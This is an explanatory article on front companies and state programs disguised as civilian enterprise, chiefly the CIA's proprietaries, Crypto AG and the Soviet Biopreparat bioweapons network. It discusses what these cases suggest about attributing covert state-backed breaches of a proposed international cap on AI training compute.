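# Front companies and state-directed programs presented as private enterprise

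## What is a state program presented as private enterprise?

A state program presented as private enterprise is government work that a company or civilian body carries out under its own name, so that outsiders take it for ordinary business. Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, is one of the better documented cases. The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the firm in 1970 and rigged its machines so that the agencies could read customers' messages. Over its lifetime the firm supplied some 120 countries, according to TRT World's *Parliament says Switzerland benefitted from CIA-controlled encryption firm*.

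Governments have used such arrangements for espionage, covert war and making weapons they had promised not to make. The largest known weapons case is Biopreparat, a Soviet organization that developed biological weapons behind a civilian front. These cases are now also relevant to AI, because some researchers want an international agreement to limit how much computation anyone may use to train a model. Private companies do much of that training, so if one secretly broke the limit, the other parties would want to know whether its government was behind it. Past cover companies offer some evidence of how hard that would be to establish.

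### The range of arrangements

People use "front company" for anything from a company that is only a nameplate on a door to a working airline. The table separates five arrangements by who pays, who chooses the work, and which insiders know whom it serves. Real cases often fall between two rows.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who decides | Who inside knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Front company**: appears to do ordinary business but exists to carry out or hide another party's work | The state, usually through intermediaries | The state | The few people who run it |
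| **Cover organization**: a real civilian body, often with real output, that also houses a secret state program | The state, plus any paying customers | The state for the secret work, managers for much of the rest | A cleared minority; other staff see only the civilian work |
| **State-directed firm**: a genuine company that does a particular piece of work on a government's instructions | Its owners and customers, sometimes with help from the state | The state for that piece of work, the owners for everything else | Some executives and some of the people on the job |
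| **Ordinary contractor**: sells goods or services to the state | The state, at an agreed price | The state sets the requirement; the firm decides how to meet it | Managers and project staff know who the customer is |
| **Firm acting alone** | Its owners, lenders and customers | Its owners and managers | Whoever does the work; the government may know nothing |

A US Senate (1976) inquiry into the intelligence agencies, usually called the Church Committee, gives an unusually full inside account of the first two kinds. The CIA called them "proprietaries", meaning businesses that it wholly owned. Some only appeared to trade, and a few were "notional", with no legal existence. Others did real business. An import-export firm set up to explain one officer's presence in a foreign country would trade just enough to support the story, and usually cost $25,000 or less to set up. The largest proprietary,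 Air America, was an airline that supported CIA operations in Southeast Asia and made significant profits.

Air America is an example of why money is a poor guide to what a firm is doing. Its cover was a commercial flying service working on US government contracts. Anyone who checked would have found government money, correctly concluded that the airline was a contractor, and missed the secret work. Ownership can also mislead. The CIA owned its notional firms and its airline, but a state-directed firm may have no government shareholder. The Senate committee mentions something close to that arrangement. The CIA's proprietaries needed banks and insurers, and senior managers at those genuine companies received clearance to know about CIA business. The agency sometimes used these contacts for information or assistance.

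All five rows assume that government and private business are separate. The committee thought this was generally true of the United States but not of a "totalitarian society", where it considered the two essentially one. That was a Cold War generalization, and it does not establish how independent any particular company is today. Still, the assumption is harder to apply where a government can informally instruct almost any firm, because an outside observer then has less reason to expect a shell company or a hidden shareholder.

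### Why a state uses a company, and what it costs

Secrecy is the obvious motive. A commercial firm gives an intelligence officer a reason to live abroad, and it can buy property without connecting the purchase to a government. One cover can also create the need for another. When four airmen died in the CIA's failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, the agency had to improvise support for their families. In 1962 it set up a group of insurance companies, most of them abroad, with $4 million in capital. These companies could pay death and disability benefits when a payment traceable to the US government would have exposed an operation.

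A company can also reach customers, suppliers and staff who would refuse to deal with a foreign government's secret program. Crypto AG did business under the guise of Swiss neutrality, as Swissinfo put it. Its customers included Iran, which probably would not have knowingly bought cipher machines from the CIA. Similarly, a supplier might sell a drug manufacturer equipment that it would never sell to a weapons laboratory, and a scientist might make the same distinction when choosing a job. The issue already arises with AI chips. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese entities rent in data centers abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Rules like these make a buyer or tenant with no visible link to a restricted country more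 valuable.

Deniability matters most once secrecy has failed. If the work comes to light, the government can say the company acted alone, and its accusers must prove otherwise.

Despite these advantages, using a company involves more people who might expose the program. The CIA's "Security Project" was a group of firms that sold guard services, document destruction and background checks to ordinary customers while doing investigations for the agency. By the time of the Senate inquiry it had shrunk to a single office, but that office still had four staff agents, five contract agents and fourteen employees of the firm. Any of them might talk, and so might a banker, an accountant or a former colleague. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) likewise note that how well a whistleblower program works depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and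 how loyal they are. A state can tell fewer people, but uninformed employees may ask awkward questions about what the firm is for.

A front company's accounts also have to be plausible. The Security Project's firm never made a true profit, but it showed a small one in its accounts and paid federal and state taxes on it to keep up its image among competitors. Its premises also had to look right. After the agency repaired weaknesses in the cover, one official judged that the company "would withstand any inquiries, except that of an official Government investigation". That exception matters for an international agreement, because when the government is the sponsor, its own police and auditors are the investigators least likely to examine the company.

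A less obvious drawback is weaker control. CIA officials worried that firms operating at a distance would not do as they were told. In 1964 one of them complained that nobody in the Security Project had clearly settled at what level policy decisions should be made, so that "everyone may take credit but no one could be blamed". If people with full access to the files could not tell who was in charge, there may never have been a clear chain of command for an outsider to find.

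It is less clear how far the risk of exposure deters governments. The committee linked the sale of one CIA airline, Southern Air Transport, and the break-up of another, Intermountain Aviation, to press exposure. It also reported that the agency had cut its operating proprietaries by about half since the mid-1960s, partly because of guidelines that followed a 1967 scandal over its secret links with a student association. An agency commentator insisted that changing priorities had mattered more than embarrassment. The agency had reason to prefer that explanation, but the war in Southeast Asia was winding down in the same years, so both explanations are probably partly true.

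### Three questions of attribution

Attribution means establishing who is responsible for an act, which requires finding out what happened, who did it, and whether a state directed it. Physical or technical evidence can often show what happened, as when an engineer takes a cipher machine apart. Records of ownership, employment and purchases can help identify who did it. State direction is harder to establish because a government must have instructed or controlled the specific act, and the evidence may be a conversation or a classified file. A state can own, fund or regulate a company without directing everything it does. Courts have developed conflicting tests for how much control is enough.

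Crypto AG shows that different facts about a front company can become known at very different times. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2020) wrote in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* that people in the field had long known the company was weakening its machines for the Americans. The formerly classified documents that gave the details were new in 2020. Outsiders had been broadly right about the machines, the manufacturer and even the beneficiary, but documentary proof had to come from a sponsor's own files.

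Even those files left the Swiss government's role in dispute. According to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), a parliamentary committee found that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known about the ownership since 1993 and had used that knowledge to decrypt foreign communications, but had failed to inform the responsible minister. A CIA document claimed that Kaspar Villiger, a former cabinet minister, knew who owned the firm and had kept quiet. Swissinfo reported that Villiger told reporters the notes about him were incorrect. So even though the act, the company and its secret owners were all known, judging the Swiss government's part still depended partly on weighing a note in a foreign agency's file against a politician's denial. That dispute concerned only what a minister knew, and it would take more evidence to show that a government gave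 an order.

### What a compute cap would limit

Training an AI model means adjusting its parameters, a very large set of numbers, until the model performs well on example data. Each adjustment takes arithmetic, and the size of a training run is measured by its total number of arithmetic operations, called floating-point operations, or FLOP. A compute cap is an agreed upper limit on that total. Its supporters would mostly prefer to limit what a model can do, but before training, nobody can reliably predict that, while the amount of arithmetic is fairly easy to estimate.

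An H100-equivalent measures capacity, meaning how fast a set of chips can do the arithmetic. It equals one Nvidia H100, a chip built for AI work, which performs 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. The two units connect in a simple way:

*total FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds*

The most detailed proposal for a cap is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization that wants to halt work toward AI far more capable than humans. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have the United States and China lead a coalition with the following limits:

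- Nobody may carry out a training run above 10^24 FLOP.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval in advance and are subject to monitoring. Smaller runs need neither.
- Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, must stay in declared facilities open to monitoring.

A ban with a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, covers further training of models that existed before the agreement. Chips in different buildings count as one cluster if fast links connect them or if they run the same job.

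The chip limit supports the training limit. An H100 runs about twice as fast at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit, and if a developer achieves half of that 8-bit speed in practice, each chip performs roughly 10^15 operations a second. Sixteen chips then need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. About 130 chips would reach 10^24, the banned level, in 90 days, and would cost around $4 million at the draft's 2025 prices. Many companies could afford that without government help, so an observer could infer little about who was behind a run from its being just over the limit. Such a run would also be hard to detect. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100.

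The drafters describe their numbers as best guesses. The ban would cover training runs smaller than those used for some models that already existed in 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A fixed cap also becomes less strict as methods improve. The drafters cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls each year to a third of the previous year's level. On that trend, a run of 10^24 FLOP in two years would match one of about 9 × 10^24 today. They would therefore also restrict some AI research and let a technical body propose changes to the thresholds.

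Each government would promise not to exceed the limits or permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to do so. The wording covers both ministries and private companies, but a government that orders a secret run does something very different from one that fails to notice it. Scher and colleagues name covert state-backed projects inside member countries as one way the agreement could fail.

No international compute cap was in force at the start of December 2026, and public reporting gave no sign that one was close. After a September summit with China's leader Xi Jinping, President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to Jamaica Gleaner's *China, US agree to establish AI safety channel* (2026). The two governments agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, but it was not yet operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign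 SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). When the leaders met again that month, they agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI. The US Treasury secretary's account of the meeting, as The Straits Times reported it, mentioned no limit on training.

AI companies have also made proposals. On November 30 OpenAI suggested industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, with the first threshold tied to whether developers can reliably monitor a model, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The same day Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, published an essay on AI legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants regulators to be able to block unsafe training and developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, according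 to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic also voluntarily postponed the start of its next model's main training run from November to January, but none of Amodei's five principles caps computation.

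## How was Biopreparat made to look civilian?

Biopreparat was a Soviet state organization that produced vaccines and antibiotics and also secretly developed biological weapons. It was a cover organization as the table above uses the term. Much of its civilian work was real, and many of the people doing it did not know that it helped disguise the weapons program. The Soviet leadership set up Biopreparat in the early 1970s, while promising other governments that it would give up biological weapons.

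### The founding decisions

In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The treaty came into force in March 1975. Leitenberg (2014) notes in his testimony to the US Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, that the original British draft also banned research and provided for on-site inspections. American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. A laboratory could therefore study dangerous microbes without breaking the treaty, and foreign inspectors had no right to visit and ask about the work.

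Soviet leaders decided to expand their weapons program before they signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Leitenberg dates the approval to the end of 1971. Sources disagree about when Biopreparat began, mainly because several decisions went into creating it. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes the first two decisions below.

- **1971:** In a top-secret edict, the leadership gave military biotechnology high priority and ordered the creation of Biopreparat.
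- **1973:** The Communist Party's Central Committee and the government approved a joint decree under which the work went ahead. A Central Committee decision of June 25 that year also provided for the 15th Directorate, the Defense Ministry department that ran the weapons program.
- **April 24, 1974:** Glavmikrobioprom, the civilian agency for the microbiological industry, issued the order that brought Biopreparat into existence as an organization.

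*Biopreparat*, an undated web page by the Federation of American Scientists, gives the year 1973 but does not name a decision. That date probably refers to the joint decree. Also in 1974, the leadership issued a separate edict on using biotechnology in medicine, agriculture and industry, which gave the new organization a respectable reason to build laboratories and hire biologists.

Some of the scientists behind the plan may have cared more about advancing Soviet biology than about developing weapons. Soviet biology was far behind the West, largely because the state backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, until 1964. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Politburo, wanted to catch up in genetic engineering, and Zilinskas argues that he got the money by stressing its military uses. Ovchinnikov supposedly said that the Central Committee would not pay for ten new drugs,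 "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas acknowledges that the quote may be apocryphal, but several former weapons scientists told him and Leitenberg that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons research and saw it as a route to influence and funding.

### How the cover worked

The first part of Biopreparat's cover was its formal place in the economy, under Glavmikrobioprom. The Soviet Union already had a large civilian industry making pharmaceuticals, dietary supplements and protein from single-celled organisms, so a new institute that bought fermenters, the tanks for growing microbes, would not have seemed out of place. Soviet officials called such a prepared cover story a "legend". Zilinskas counts the availability of this one among six factors behind the decision to expand the weapons program.

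Biopreparat's leaders came from the armed forces. Its first director, Vsevolod Ogarkov, was a reserve major general, and Yuri Kalinin, who ran it from 1980 to 2001, was a reserve lieutenant general. Kanatzhan Alibekov (later Ken Alibek), first deputy director from 1988 to 1992, was a colonel. Anyone who learned their ranks would have had reason to suspect military involvement, but not proof, since former officers also run civilian enterprises in many countries.

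Biopreparat institutes working on weapons nominally answered to a civilian agency but actually followed directives from the 15th Directorate, according to Zilinskas (2006) in *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program*. The same was true of institutes under the ministries of health and agriculture. The directorate concealed its own identity with the code name Post Office Box A-1968.

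It is unclear to what extent military money supported the civilian side or civilian money supported the weapons work. Historians generally believe the Defense Ministry paid for the weapons work, but its files on the program are closed. In a 2013 interview, Vadim Ivanov, then the head of Ovchinnikov's old institute, recalled strong financial support under the 1973 decree and two later ones, but the published extract does not break this support down by budget.

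Biopreparat made real medicines, which became more important over time. By 1988 the network had about 40 facilities in 15 cities and controlled the country's production of vaccines, antibiotics and other essential medicines. Alibek, whose career had been in weapons, was by then also one of its main contacts with Western pharmaceutical companies. A visiting executive could have negotiated with Biopreparat about a genuine product and left with no reason to doubt that it was a civilian organization.

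Some of Biopreparat's factories were dual-use plants that made ordinary microbiological products in peacetime but could switch to agents for weapons in a war. The Soviet government began work on one at Berdsk, near Novosibirsk, in 1957 and ordered another at Omutninsk in 1958, long before it created Biopreparat. A Defense Ministry technical bureau kept the plants' military sections ready. Both plants passed to Biopreparat in June 1974, and most of the bureau's key staff also moved there that year.

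Leitenberg counts at least seven or eight such standby plants across the whole weapons program. Together they could have begun producing thousands of tons of agent within a year of receiving the order. Standby capacity is easier to hide than a stockpile because a plant need not contain any weapons until the order is given. An inspector who found no anthrax would still have had to decide whether the equipment made sense for the plant's stated products.

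### What the staff knew

The cover also had to convince people inside the program. The Soviet program to develop weapons against humans was code-named Ferment. A separate program, Problem 5, was for defense against biological attack and dangerous natural diseases. Its main institutes belonged to the anti-plague system, a public health network under the Ministry of Health.

Problem 5, a real defensive program, was also the cover story for Ferment, the offensive program. If a regional official became curious about a local Biopreparat institute, Zilinskas writes, the institute would reply that its research was defensive and therefore secret. This was a good answer because it explained both the security and the microbes, and it was consistent with the Biological Weapons Convention, which allows defensive work.

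Most of the scientists, engineers and technicians on Ferment, the weapons program, did not know its overall purpose. Individual projects had their own cover stories, so work on a dangerous virus might be presented as vaccine development. Biopreparat scientists who knew about Ferment also knew about Problem 5, since they used it as cover, but those working on Problem 5 knew nothing about Ferment, except perhaps for some institute directors. Access to Ferment required a special "F" clearance, which very few officials held at the start.

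A project on glanders and melioidosis, two animal diseases that people can catch, illustrates how weapons work could look civilian. It ran from 1983 to 1990 and involved three institutes. The anti-plague institute in Volgograd supplied bacteria and good methods for growing them. Biopreparat's institute at Lyubuchany, near Moscow, made antibodies and studied how the bacteria caused disease. Another Biopreparat institute, at Obolensk, turned the bacteria into strains suitable for weapons, worked out how to dry them, and began pilot production. The weapons purpose was obvious only at Obolensk. A scientist in Volgograd could have spent years on the project believing it was public health research, and much of the work at Lyubuchany would also have looked like ordinary immunology.

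The KGB, the Soviet security service, gave staff who knew about the weapons a different story. All the former scientists from secret laboratories whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended its compulsory briefings, where officers told them that the United States was still developing biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. In fact, President Nixon had ended the American program in 1969. According to Zilinskas, General Yefim Smirnov, who headed the 15th Directorate, probably argued that the Americans had moved the work into private companies and universities.

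The suspicion was wrong but not ridiculous. Before 1969, the US Army had given 440 contracts to 181 industrial firms as part of its program. Until mid-1971, the FBI and the army also used a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence, falsely, that a secret program continued. Leitenberg concludes from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that these messages did not influence the decision to violate the treaty. Even so, it is worrying that the accusation survived although Soviet intelligence never located the supposed American program. A government that hides weapons work in civilian institutes may easily believe that its rivals do too, and a rival would struggle to prove that none of its companies was involved.

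### The main sites

Zilinskas lists five Biopreparat facilities among the major sites of the offensive program in the 1980s. The Institute of Applied Microbiology at Obolensk worked on bacteria and had at least forty fermentation tanks, each two stories tall. The Institute of Molecular Biology, usually called Vector, specialized in viruses at Koltsovo, near Novosibirsk. The wider program weaponized several viruses, including smallpox and Marburg virus, which kills most of the people it infects and had no vaccine.

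The Leningrad institute had a reassuring name, the Institute of Ultra-Pure Biopreparations. Its director, Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected to Britain in 1989, had originally specialized in polymers for biological uses. The Russian government later admitted that the institute did weapons research, so that basic fact depends less on a defector's word. The Spectator (1993) reported that Russian officials had given the United Nations a declaration naming Leningrad, Obolensk and Koltsovo as sites of the offensive research.

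Stepnogorsk, in northern Kazakhstan, was a production site that replaced a military plant in Sverdlovsk, which closed after a deadly anthrax leak in 1979. Its official title, the Progress Scientific and Production Base, revealed very little about its work. Its estimated wartime capacity, as distinct from its actual output, was about 300 metric tons of anthrax spores in a ten-month production cycle. Lyubuchany, the fifth site, was mentioned earlier in connection with the glanders project.

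### How large it was

Published figures for Biopreparat vary a good deal, and they often count different things:

- Leitenberg gives 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a test island in the Aral Sea. This covers the entire weapons program, including facilities under the ministries of defense, agriculture and health.
- The Federation of American Scientists gives Biopreparat alone about forty facilities, of which a dozen were major complexes.
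- For the weapons program at its peak, the same page has 25,000 to 32,000 people in 20 to 30 military and civilian laboratories, and another 10,000 or so in Defense Ministry laboratories. It also cites other estimates of at least 47 sites and more than 40,000 workers, of whom 9,000 were scientists.

The two peak staff figures add up to 35,000 to 42,000, which is close to the alternative total. Some other accounts put Biopreparat alone at 30,000 to 40,000, and the highest estimates for the whole program reach 65,000. It seems safe to say that Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people. A more exact number would require deciding whether to count, for example, workers at an antibiotics factory who never entered its military section.

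The split between civilian and weapons work is even less certain. The Federation of American Scientists says that the staff were "more or less evenly divided" between new weapons and "cures and antidotes", but gives no date or method for this estimate. Work on cures and antidotes is not quite the same as civilian work, since an army that plans to use a disease as a weapon wants to protect its own soldiers from it. The balance must also have changed when Biopreparat took on much more of the pharmaceutical industry in the second half of the 1980s. The even split is best treated as a rough impression of one period.

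### How good the evidence is

Most public knowledge of Biopreparat comes from people who worked there. The two best-known memoirs are Alibek's *Biohazard* (1999) and *Biowarrior* (2003), by the microbiologist Igor Domaradskij. Both men knew the institutes and the people who ran them, so their accounts of daily work deserve a lot of weight. They are less reliable on matters outside Biopreparat. Zilinskas points out that Soviet compartmentalization would have left them with little information even about the defensive program in the anti-plague institutes. Alibek also described plans to load biological agents onto intercontinental missiles, but Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet Union had such a warhead.

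The standard history is *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Leitenberg and Zilinskas. They interviewed former Biopreparat employees and compared their accounts with memoirs and the work of Russian journalists. The book is a much better source than any single memoir, but it is not fully independent of the memoirs, because so many of the witnesses came from the same organization. Some of the most important evidence is also second-hand. For example, Ovchinnikov is supposed to have made the case for the new program in a memorandum to the Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971. This account comes from Pasechnik, who never read the memorandum but had heard roughly what was in it from friends in the Academy of Sciences.

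Rimmington's *The Soviet Union's Invisible Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2021) draws on official papers about Biopreparat in Russian state archives and on interviews with British bioscience companies that had dealt with it. Administrative records are much better than memories for establishing when an agency issued an order or transferred a factory. The companies can describe how the organization looked to outsiders at the time, which former insiders cannot. Neither source is likely to show what the General Staff wanted the weapons for.

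A second set of papers comes from Vitaly Katayev, who worked on the Central Committee's staff. Hoffman (2010) published translations of several in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, including a May 1990 letter in which Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for military industry, described the program to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Hoffman considers the letter highly selective and concludes that Soviet officials were lying to each other as well as to the world. Even a genuine internal document may therefore contain part of the cover story.

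It is not completely clear from the papers what Gorbachev knew, or when. Hoffman thinks his role before Zaikov wrote to him in 1990 is unclear. Leitenberg, who used Politburo documents from the same years, is certain that Gorbachev knew about the illegal program while he was denying it to Western leaders. Zilinskas reports that Gorbachev approved a secret decree in 1987 to scale the program back. If that is right, he must have known something about it three years before Zaikov's letter.

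### What Biopreparat's managers could not know

Biopreparat's managers could not explain why the organization existed because the important decisions came from above them. The Politburo, the Central Committee and the General Staff decided to start the program and determined what the military should do with the results. Zilinskas says that even senior people at Biopreparat lacked the clearance to know about those discussions. What they did know often came from military scientists who talked too freely while working with them or relaxing afterward. Leitenberg and Zilinskas always asked their interviewees how the Soviet Union planned to use the weapons, but none had seen the plans. Many thought China was the target, but this was an educated guess.

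Secrecy was strict at the top as well. American researchers interviewed former Soviet strategic planners between 1990 and 1993 and produced two volumes on their plans and intentions. Zilinskas found that the words "biology" and "biological" do not appear in either volume. Some of the planners probably knew nothing about the program, and others may have chosen not to mention it. Russian law still threatens prison for anyone who reveals details of classified programs from before 1992, and Zilinskas wrote in 2006 that nobody from the Defense Ministry had yet spoken truthfully about the ministry's part.

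Large gaps remain in what is known about Biopreparat. Davis (2014), in *The Elephant in the Room*, set out a list of them for Congress. He had spent ten years in British defense intelligence and helped to debrief Pasechnik. Among other things, he asked what had happened to the experimental results from Biopreparat's institutes, the strains developed for weapons, and the plans for using them. These questions concern what the program achieved and what it was for.

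### How far it works as a precedent

Biopreparat was a state body posing as civilian industry, not a private firm, and the distinction matters for what it can teach about attribution. The Soviet state owned almost all industry, so its ownership of a group of drug factories was no secret. The cover hid the military customer and the purpose of the work. When the United States and Britain protested in 1990, Soviet leaders could not plausibly blame a rogue company, and they denied any wrongdoing. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze's talking points for his American counterpart that August, in the version Hoffman published, read, "We have no biological weapons."

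Biopreparat is strong evidence that a government can run a very large prohibited program inside a working civilian industry and keep most of the staff ignorant of it. This matters for a compute cap because AI training also takes place in facilities with ordinary commercial uses. But Biopreparat is weak evidence on whether outsiders could tell a private developer acting on government orders from one acting alone, since nobody had to make that distinction in its case.

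The ignorance of Biopreparat's managers seems relevant to private firms. Pasechnik ran an institute and Alibek was the organization's second-ranking official, yet neither could give a first-hand account of how the leadership made its decisions. An engineer who reported a secret training run at a private AI company might be in a worse position. She could perhaps describe the run and name the executive who ordered it without knowing whether anyone in the government had asked him to.

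## How was Biopreparat exposed, and what did inspections settle?

Western governments learned what Biopreparat was for mainly from two of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik and Ken Alibek. American and British officials already suspected a Soviet weapons program when Pasechnik defected in 1989, but they had badly underestimated it. His account led to inspections between 1991 and 1994. The inspectors saw a lot of suspicious equipment, but they never got into the military laboratories, and Russia now denies that an offensive program existed.

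### What the West believed before 1989

Western governments paid little attention to biological weapons in the 1970s. *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) reports that after the United States gave up its own program and the 1972 treaty followed, these governments closed intelligence desks, cut budgets, and moved or retired the people who understood the subject. Davis recalls that a senior British policy official called the threat "nebulous" in 1979. President Nixon's 1969 announcement had also left the impression that the American program never produced a usable weapon. That impression was false, but it would have made a large Soviet effort seem pointless.

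The intelligence that existed was patchy. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, quoted in FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, judged American reporting from the 1970s "meager and often of dubious value" and reporting from the 1980s only somewhat better. Still, some of it was right. *Russia Biological Overview*, by the American nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, lists several places that US and British agencies had identified as possible weapons sites, including Biopreparat's dual-use plants at Berdsk and Omutninsk.

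Satellite images could not settle what these plants were for. They can show a large building, a fence and storage tanks, but a vaccine factory can have all of these. They cannot show which microbe is growing inside or whether the plant is on standby for a war. The best account of the inspections comes from David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the visits described below. *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002) says that every site his teams saw in Russia could have served peaceful or military purposes. Kelly found satellite images helpful for planning the visits.

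### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In 1979 anthrax infected at least 77 people in Sverdlovsk and killed 66 to 68 of them. A military microbiology facility there, Compound 19, had accidentally released a small quantity of dry spores. Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat from the city's markets and contact with diseased animals.

The official explanation was medically plausible, because people can catch anthrax by eating infected meat or handling infected animals. Those routes cause disease of the gut or skin, while inhaled spores cause disease of the lungs, so the form of the illness was good evidence of its source. Western analysts suspected the lung form from the reports that reached them but could not examine the evidence in the city. In April 1988 Soviet scientists traveled to the United States to defend the official account.

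After Pasechnik left, Soviet officials discussed changing their account of the accident. Hoffman published a December 1989 memorandum that records a decision to keep blaming natural causes, though it also contains a hint of a link with the military compound. In January 1990, the Foreign Ministry proposed telling Western governments that the accident was under investigation and exchanging some information with the Americans. Defense Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that an exchange would contradict the Soviet Union's claim that it had never had biological weapons. The Foreign Ministry withdrew the language within a day.

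In 1992, Russia let a team of Western scientists led by Matthew Meselson visit Sverdlovsk. They examined data on the outbreak, interviewed survivors, and concluded that the spores had come from the military facility, which most experts now accept. This is probably the best example from the Soviet program of outsiders establishing an important fact without a defector, although they needed Russian permission and had to wait 13 years. The team could not determine who had authorized the anthrax production or what the armed forces meant to do with it.

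### Pasechnik's account

Pasechnik reached Britain in late October 1989 and described a network that was much larger than Western officials had imagined and that worked on genetically engineered microbes. Few people in the West had heard of him, and officials at first treated his account with caution, according to his obituary in The Guardian (2001).

The two governments had some means of checking Pasechnik's account. By the mid-1980s they had gathered substantial intelligence suggesting that the Soviet Union had started an offensive program after the treaty came into force. Kelly says such intelligence was invaluable in judging whether a defector was credible. The governments later asked to visit institutes that Pasechnik knew well, which let them compare his descriptions with the buildings and equipment.

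The United States and Britain first had to gain access to Biopreparat's sites. President Bush did not raise the program when he met Gorbachev at Malta in December 1989. The American and British ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow on May 14, 1990, and three days later Secretary of State James Baker gave Shevardnadze a paper on the program during a car trip. Shevardnadze said he did not think it could be true but would check. Bush raised the program with Gorbachev in June, and later that year Gorbachev invited the two countries to send a team to Biopreparat sites.

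### The visits of January 1991

The invitation had no conditions at first, but the two sides then negotiated at length over how long each visit would last, what counted as the site, what the team could record, and which vaccinations its members needed. Kelly thinks these negotiations gave the Soviet side time to clean up and prepare a cover story for each institute. By late 1990 the Soviet side was also asking for return visits to Western facilities.

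The American and British team had at most 15 people, including interpreters and logistics staff. In January 1991 it visited four of the institutes described earlier: Obolensk, Koltsovo, Leningrad and the immunology institute near Moscow. The table lists the main disputes Kelly reports.

| Institute | What the visitors found or asked about | How the hosts responded |
|---|---|---|
| Obolensk | Aerosol test chambers and plague laboratories | Refused access, citing quarantine |
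| Obolensk | A chamber for explosive aerosol tests | Resisted a closer look |
| Koltsovo | Smallpox research | Technical staff admitted it; senior officials contradicted them |
| Koltsovo | Work on the smallpox family of viruses in a chamber capable of explosive dispersal | Could not properly account for it |
| Leningrad | Aerosol and explosive test chambers | Said they were for agricultural projects |
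| Leningrad | Milling machines inside containment | Said they ground salt |
| Leningrad | Studies of plague, including how to produce it | Misrepresented the work |

An aerosol chamber is a sealed space for studying microbes as a fine airborne mist. In *Biohazard*, Alibek describes one such test reported by scientists at Obolensk. They strapped half a dozen rabbits to boards, fitted them with masks, and released bursts of a genetically altered microbe into the air the animals breathed. A vaccine developer might expose animals in much the same way to see whether a vaccine protected them. An explosive chamber is harder to explain in a medical institute, because its obvious use is to test whether microbes survive being scattered by a munition.

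The exchange at Koltsovo was revealing because the scientists and their superiors gave different answers. For a cover story to work, everyone an inspector might question has to give the same account, including people who have not rehearsed it. The visitors had little chance to pursue the contradiction because they could not work with documents, the two sides disagreed over taking samples, and time was short. Hoffman writes that they left more suspicious than they had arrived, but the Soviet authorities still denied any violation.

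A Soviet team made its own tour of the United States in December 1991. It chose three sites that had contributed to the pre-1969 American weapons program and a Pennsylvania contractor that supplied vaccines to the military. At Pine Bluff in Arkansas, the visitors saw decaying storage bunkers, fermenters and abandoned lines for filling weapons, and they said the United States had a mothballed capability. Kelly dismisses this as an attempt to match the Western accusations, and he is probably right. Even so, the Soviets could present old American fermenters as a weapons reserve, much as they could present their own new ones as medical equipment.

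### What Alibek added

Alibek had been on the Soviet side for visits in both countries. After he arrived in the United States in 1992, he confirmed that his colleagues had deceived the inspectors during the visits and beforehand. His account was a valuable check on Pasechnik's because he knew what the hosts had been trying to hide, and he knew far more about the whole network than Pasechnik did. According to NTI, he told his debriefers that independent Russia was continuing parts of the program.

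Alibek's memoir also shows why an organization's own records might have misled an inspector. Biopreparat's staff charts listed Valery Butuzov as an engineer, but he was often absent and nobody seemed to know what he did. When Alibek asked why the organization did not fire him, the first deputy director told him it was none of his business. Alibek learned that Butuzov was a colonel in the KGB's foreign intelligence branch only after taking over the deputy director's job. Even then, Biopreparat's own KGB chief could not tell him why Butuzov was there. Butuzov himself eventually told Alibek that his service had sent him because it thought biological agents more promising than chemicals. This is one man's recollection of private conversations. If it is accurate, a second secret employer had placed an officer in Biopreparat, and even senior managers could not have explained his orders to an inspector.

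### Russia's admission and the trilateral agreement

In April 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the president of newly independent Russia, banned offensive biological work by decree. That year he also publicly acknowledged that the Soviet program had violated the treaty. Kelly credits the Western effort with encouraging the admission. The admission was stronger evidence of the program's purpose than any piece of equipment, but it too came from inside the government responsible.

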